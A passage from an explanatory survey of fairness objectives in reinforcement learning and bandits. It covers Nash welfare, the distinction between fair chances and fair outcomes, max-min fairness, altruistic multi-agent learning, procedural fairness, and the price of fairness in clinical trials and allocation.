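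Fan and colleagues' algorithm estimates the future rewards to each person from each action, adds what that person has already received, and picks the action with the highest Nash welfare. They tested it on a simulated taxi that earned a separate reward for each of several routes. The algorithm achieved higher Nash welfare than maximizing any weighted sum of the rewards, because every choice of weights left some route unserved. An agent that worked on one route for 227 steps before moving to the next did almost as well, but finding that number required a separate search.

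A base station loses nothing by switching between users, but a taxi that drove across town after every fare to even out the totals would waste much of its time. *Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, 2019) addresses this by delaying updates to the slopes of the objective, so that the agent stays with one activity for a while.

### Fair chances or fair outcomes

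The scores for the two prizes came from taking the logarithm of what each person actually received and then averaging over chance. If we average before taking the logarithm, the agent no longer needs a memory. Flipping a coin for the second prize gives Ana and Ben an expected total of 1 each, so the sum of ln(1 + expected total) is 1.386, the same as if the agent always gave the second prize to whoever lost the first.

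Maximising the logarithm of expected reward therefore promotes fair chances, which the coin provides even though one person ends up with both prizes half the time. Maximising the expected logarithm of reward instead promotes fair outcomes, so it favours compensating the person who missed out on the first prize.

Fan and colleagues chose to optimise for fair outcomes rather than fair chances. They compare a policy that gives a reward of 1 to one of two people at random with a policy that gives both slightly less than 0.5 for certain. The logarithm of expected reward is higher for the random policy, even though every run of it leaves one person with nothing. The best policy for fair chances can be computed efficiently, but even a close approximation to the best policy for fair outcomes is intractable in general, because the problem includes allocating indivisible goods as a special case.

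*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues the opposite, that only the welfare of expected returns properly guarantees fairness. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) offers a more useful test: expected welfare suits a policy that runs once, and the welfare of expected rewards suits one that runs many times while the rewards accumulate. The second half of the test is sensible if the same people are present each time. If they change, as patients might, someone who does badly today gains nothing when a different person does well tomorrow.

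Fairness sometimes also requires giving each person a chance. If there is only one indivisible prize, the expected logarithm is ln 2 whether the agent flips a coin between Ana and Ben or always gives the prize to Ana, so maximising it gives the agent no reason to flip the coin. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection to Harsanyi's theory in 1967, and most people would probably agree that Ben is entitled to a chance.

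### Learning to help the worst-off

The smallest of several expected rewards is also their lowest possible weighted average. Max-min fairness is therefore a game between a learner, which picks a policy to raise the weighted average, and an opponent, which shifts weight to whoever has the lowest expected reward.

A learner can still choose unfairly at the right weights, because policies tie there. If one action gives Ana 1 and another gives Ben 1, equal weights make both actions worth 0.5, and a learner that maximizes only the weighted average may choose Ana every time. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a small bonus for randomness, so the learner splits its choices almost equally. Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, developed the contest into an algorithm and proved that the policy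 itself converges, not just the average of the policies tried during training. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, extended fair objectives to agents that learn only from a fixed set of past data.

Byeon and colleagues give two examples: traffic signals that should reduce waiting in every direction, and a language model that should be both helpful and safe. In the second example, a user asks how to stay awake all night to finish a project, and one answer recommends high doses of caffeine pills while another recommends calm music and rest.

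The parties here are two goals, helpfulness and safety, and giving each a fair chance makes little sense when they aren't people. Suppose one answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a second scores 0 and 1, and a sensible compromise scores 0.45 on both. Choosing between the first two with equal probability averages 0.5 on each goal, so it beats the compromise under max-min fairness of expected rewards, even though half the users would get dangerous advice.

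### Agents with a fair objective built in

So far one agent has decided for everybody. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, study groups of agents that each choose their own actions. They give agent i the objective

ln uᵢ + a × (the sum of ln uⱼ over all other agents),

where a is the altruism level. With a = 0 the agent is selfish. With a = 1 all the agents maximise the sum of logarithms, which is proportional fairness.

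They first work out how much altruism a two-player dilemma requires. Let R be the payoff to each player if both cooperate and P the payoff if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator S. When T is greater than R, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if

a ≥ (ln T − ln R) / (ln R − ln S).

In the last section's prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection was the only coarse correlated equilibrium, T, R, P and S were 4, 3, 1 and 0. Adding 1 to every payoff avoids taking the logarithm of zero and gives a threshold of 0.16, compared with 1/3 for plain payoffs. Logarithms lower the threshold because the betrayed cooperator's loss is large in percentage terms.

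The threshold still depends on the zero point. Adding 10 to the payoffs instead of 1 raises it to 0.28. Meeting the threshold ensures only that cooperation is one of the equilibria. With 1 added to the payoffs, mutual defection remains an equilibrium until the altruism level a reaches 0.76, so agents with a = 0.5 could settle on either.

For longer games, Xu and colleagues take the logarithm of each agent's expected reward from the starting position, then average over starting positions. A good start in one game therefore can't make up for a bad start in another, but good and bad luck within a game can even out. An agent's learning rule divides each party's gains by that party's expected reward, as the ratio rule does.

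They tested this in CleanUp, a simulated world where seven agents earn rewards by picking apples. Apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty, and an agent can't pick apples while it cleans. Each agent sees only its surroundings, and each game lasts 100 steps. Xu and colleagues compared agents that all maximised the sum of logarithms with agents that all maximised total reward:

| Objective | Apples per game after training | How the agents shared them |
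|---|---|---|
| Sum of logarithms | About 120 | All seven ate similar amounts |
| Total reward | About 40 | Two agents did the harvesting; Gini index near 0.8 |

The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when everyone gets the same.

The agents in the second group could have tripled their score by their own objective if they had behaved like those in the first, but they failed to learn how. The result therefore doesn't show that proportional fairness produces more apples than maximising apples. Xu and colleagues suggest that an agent rewarded for everyone's apples can hardly tell which rewards its own actions caused, and that dividing by expected reward reduces this confusion. Their other results fit this explanation. When they varied the altruism level under the fair objective, the harvest was largest at 0.7, and full altruism did worst on both apples and equality. The harvest also fell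 at 0.2, because the agents were less willing to clean.

This evidence comes from one game, in which apples grew fast enough that seven agents put little pressure on the supply. Xu and colleagues also have not proved that their algorithms converge, and they note that more recent algorithms might have done better at maximising total reward.

Their moral argument is weaker than their experiment. They object that maximising total welfare could require a healthy person to give a kidney to a dying stranger, but maximising the sum of logarithms favours the donation even more strongly. A dying person's utility is close to zero, so the kidney would raise it by an enormous percentage.

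A designer chooses the altruism level and trains the agents on the resulting fair objective, so unlike Neely's players, they cannot refuse to take part. This is reasonable for a company's own warehouse robots, but not for agents with different owners, each of whom could gain by supplying a selfish one. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent facing one with an altruism level above 0.76 would defect and get 4 instead of 3, while its partner kept cooperating and got 0. At a lower level, the partner would defect too if it expected betrayal. In CleanUp, a selfish agent could spend all its time picking apples while the others cleaned. The experiments gave every agent in a group the same altruism level, so they do not measure how much a selfish agent would gain.

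### Sharing without taking turns

The Gini index compares totals, so it doesn't show whether agents take turns. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues study this problem in *The Coordination Gap* (2026), using a game about bear cubs and a jar of honey. A cub that reaches the jar alone gets a full paw of honey. If several cubs arrive together, each gets a small fixed share, but if all the cubs arrive together, none of them gets any. The cubs do best collectively by taking turns in a fixed order, so that each has the jar once per cycle.

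Papadopoulos and colleagues propose six measures of how close a group comes to this, and compare learning agents with agents that move at random. The comparison matters because chance alone makes totals look fair. If ten agents win at random, each has about 100 wins after 1,000 rounds, give or take ten. But the probability that ten successive wins go to ten different agents is only about 1 in 2,800.

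As in the single-prize experiments in the first section, the learning agents looked fair by their totals but took turns worse than random agents, here on all six measures. On one measure, they scored between 34 and 74 per cent below random agents. On another, agents without a memory of past rounds scored 20 per cent below random agents in pairs and 92 per cent below in groups of ten. Agents with a memory fell furthest below random agents in groups of five, by 76 per cent, and were only 10 per cent below in groups of ten.

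These agents used a simple learning method that Papadopoulos and colleagues chose as a minimal baseline, so more sophisticated methods might do better. Each agent also tried to maximize only its own reward and had no instruction to take turns. In earlier experiments by Robert Hawkins and Robert Goldstone with a related two-person game, some pairs of people alternated almost perfectly without being told to when they could watch each other move.

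### An equal say

Lind and Tyler, who study the psychology of justice, describe a woman who left traffic court angry because nobody had listened to her evidence, even though the judge had dismissed her case. Caiata, Blair and Larson use this story in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) to argue that fairness also depends on who influences a decision. In their setting, a group repeatedly chooses one of several options. Each option gives every member some reward, and the group has to learn what the rewards are.

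Their rule gives each of N people control of 1/N of the choices, which must go to that person's favourite option. A person's decision share is the total probability of their favourites. Maximising the product of decision shares always produces a policy that satisfies the rule. If two people like only option A and a third likes only option B, the rule requires choosing A two thirds of the time. Equal utilities would require an even split, and maximising their sum would mean always choosing A.

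The product of utilities agrees with Caiata and colleagues' equal-say rule in that case, but not when people also value their second choices. In another of their examples, Ana gets 1 from option A and 0.99 from B, while Ben gets 0 from A and 1 from B. The product of utilities is largest if the group always chooses B. The equal-say rule splits the choices evenly between A and B, because Ana would otherwise never get her favourite. Compared with always choosing B, this raises Ana's utility by 0.005 and halves Ben's.

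The rule can make everyone worse off. Suppose Ana gets 1 from A and nothing from B, Ben gets the reverse, and both get 0.9 from a third option. Equal say splits the choice between A and B, so each person gets 0.5 on average. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses in exchange for representation, which they value for its own sake. But the rule guarantees each person only a share of first choices, which is narrower than influence. If Ana and Ben really had a say, both would vote for the third option.

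In 7,776 simulated cases, losses were small on average. Here are the scores for several policies, where 1 is the best possible:

| What the policy optimises | Equal say | Equal utilities | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of decision shares | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Product of utilities | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Smallest utility | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Equality of utilities | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
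| Sum of utilities | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The policies differ little in the middle column, where even maximising the sum scores 0.97. The simulations also drew everyone's utilities from the same distribution. In an example based on real voters' rankings of four options, equal say lost 10 per cent of total utility, while maximising the product of utilities lost 1 per cent.

### The first patients in a trial

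A clinical trial has to learn which treatment works, and early patients are the most likely to get a worse one. In *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026) study how much is lost by protecting them. They treat each patient as a party and apply alpha-fairness to the patients' expected benefits. Regret is the best treatment's average benefit minus the equivalent benefit, the single expected benefit that would give the same alpha-fair value if every patient had it.

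With k treatments and T patients, they prove that in the worst case the regret of any algorithm is at least of the order of

σ √(k^max(1, α − 1) / T)

for α above 1, where σ measures how much results vary between patients. For α up to 2, this is the same as the classic limit for average benefit. Above 2, the price depends on the number of treatments. With ten treatments, reaching a given regret takes roughly ten times as many patients at α = 3 as it does for average benefit, and a hundred times as many at α = 4.

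The proof considers trials in which only one treatment works. An algorithm that doesn't yet know which one can give it to an early patient with probability only about 1/k. That patient's expected benefit is therefore small, and a high α penalizes small expected benefits heavily.

Their algorithm matches this limit up to logarithmic factors. Earlier algorithms began by trying all treatments equally often, which could take ten times as many patients for ten treatments and α above 2. The new algorithm puts the treatments in a random order and concentrates on the first few until it finds one that clearly has some benefit. It then keeps returning to that treatment as a safe option while it tests the rest.

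Under max-min fairness itself, treating later patients well could not make up for the first patient's low expected benefit. Nobody knows anything about the treatments when that patient arrives, so in the worst case the patient's expected benefit is 1/k of the best treatment's. The objective also counts expected rather than actual benefits, so a patient who draws a useless treatment in a fair lottery counts as fairly treated.

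### When luck makes max-min fairness cheap

Max-min fairness can greatly reduce total utility in the worst case, but *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (Glazner and Leshem, 2026) shows that this relative loss, called the price of fairness, can vanish in large groups. The paper considers N people and N indivisible goods, where each person's utility from each good is drawn independently from the same distribution.

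We can test whether everyone can have a utility of at least τ by drawing a line between each person and every good worth at least τ to them. They can exactly when we can pair each person with a different good along these lines. In a large random network, such a pairing becomes possible when each person has about ln N lines. The smallest utility under max-min fairness is therefore close to the level that a single draw exceeds with probability (ln N)/N.

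If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and there are 1,000 people, this level is about 0.993. Giving every good to the person who values it most would yield an average of 0.999, so max-min fairness reduces total utility by less than 1 per cent. Glazner and Leshem prove that this percentage loss also tends to zero as the number of people grows for many distributions without an upper limit, provided extreme values are rare enough, but it can do so slowly. For exponentially distributed utilities, their formula guarantees only that the loss is at most about a third with 1,000 people and less than a quarter with a million.

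These results assume that everyone's values are drawn from the same distribution. Each person then values some goods highly, and a good allocation can give them those goods. But serving the long flow in the parking-lot network or the phone far from the base station always takes more of the shared resource, so adding more independent draws does not remove the conflict between helping the worst-off and maximizing the total.
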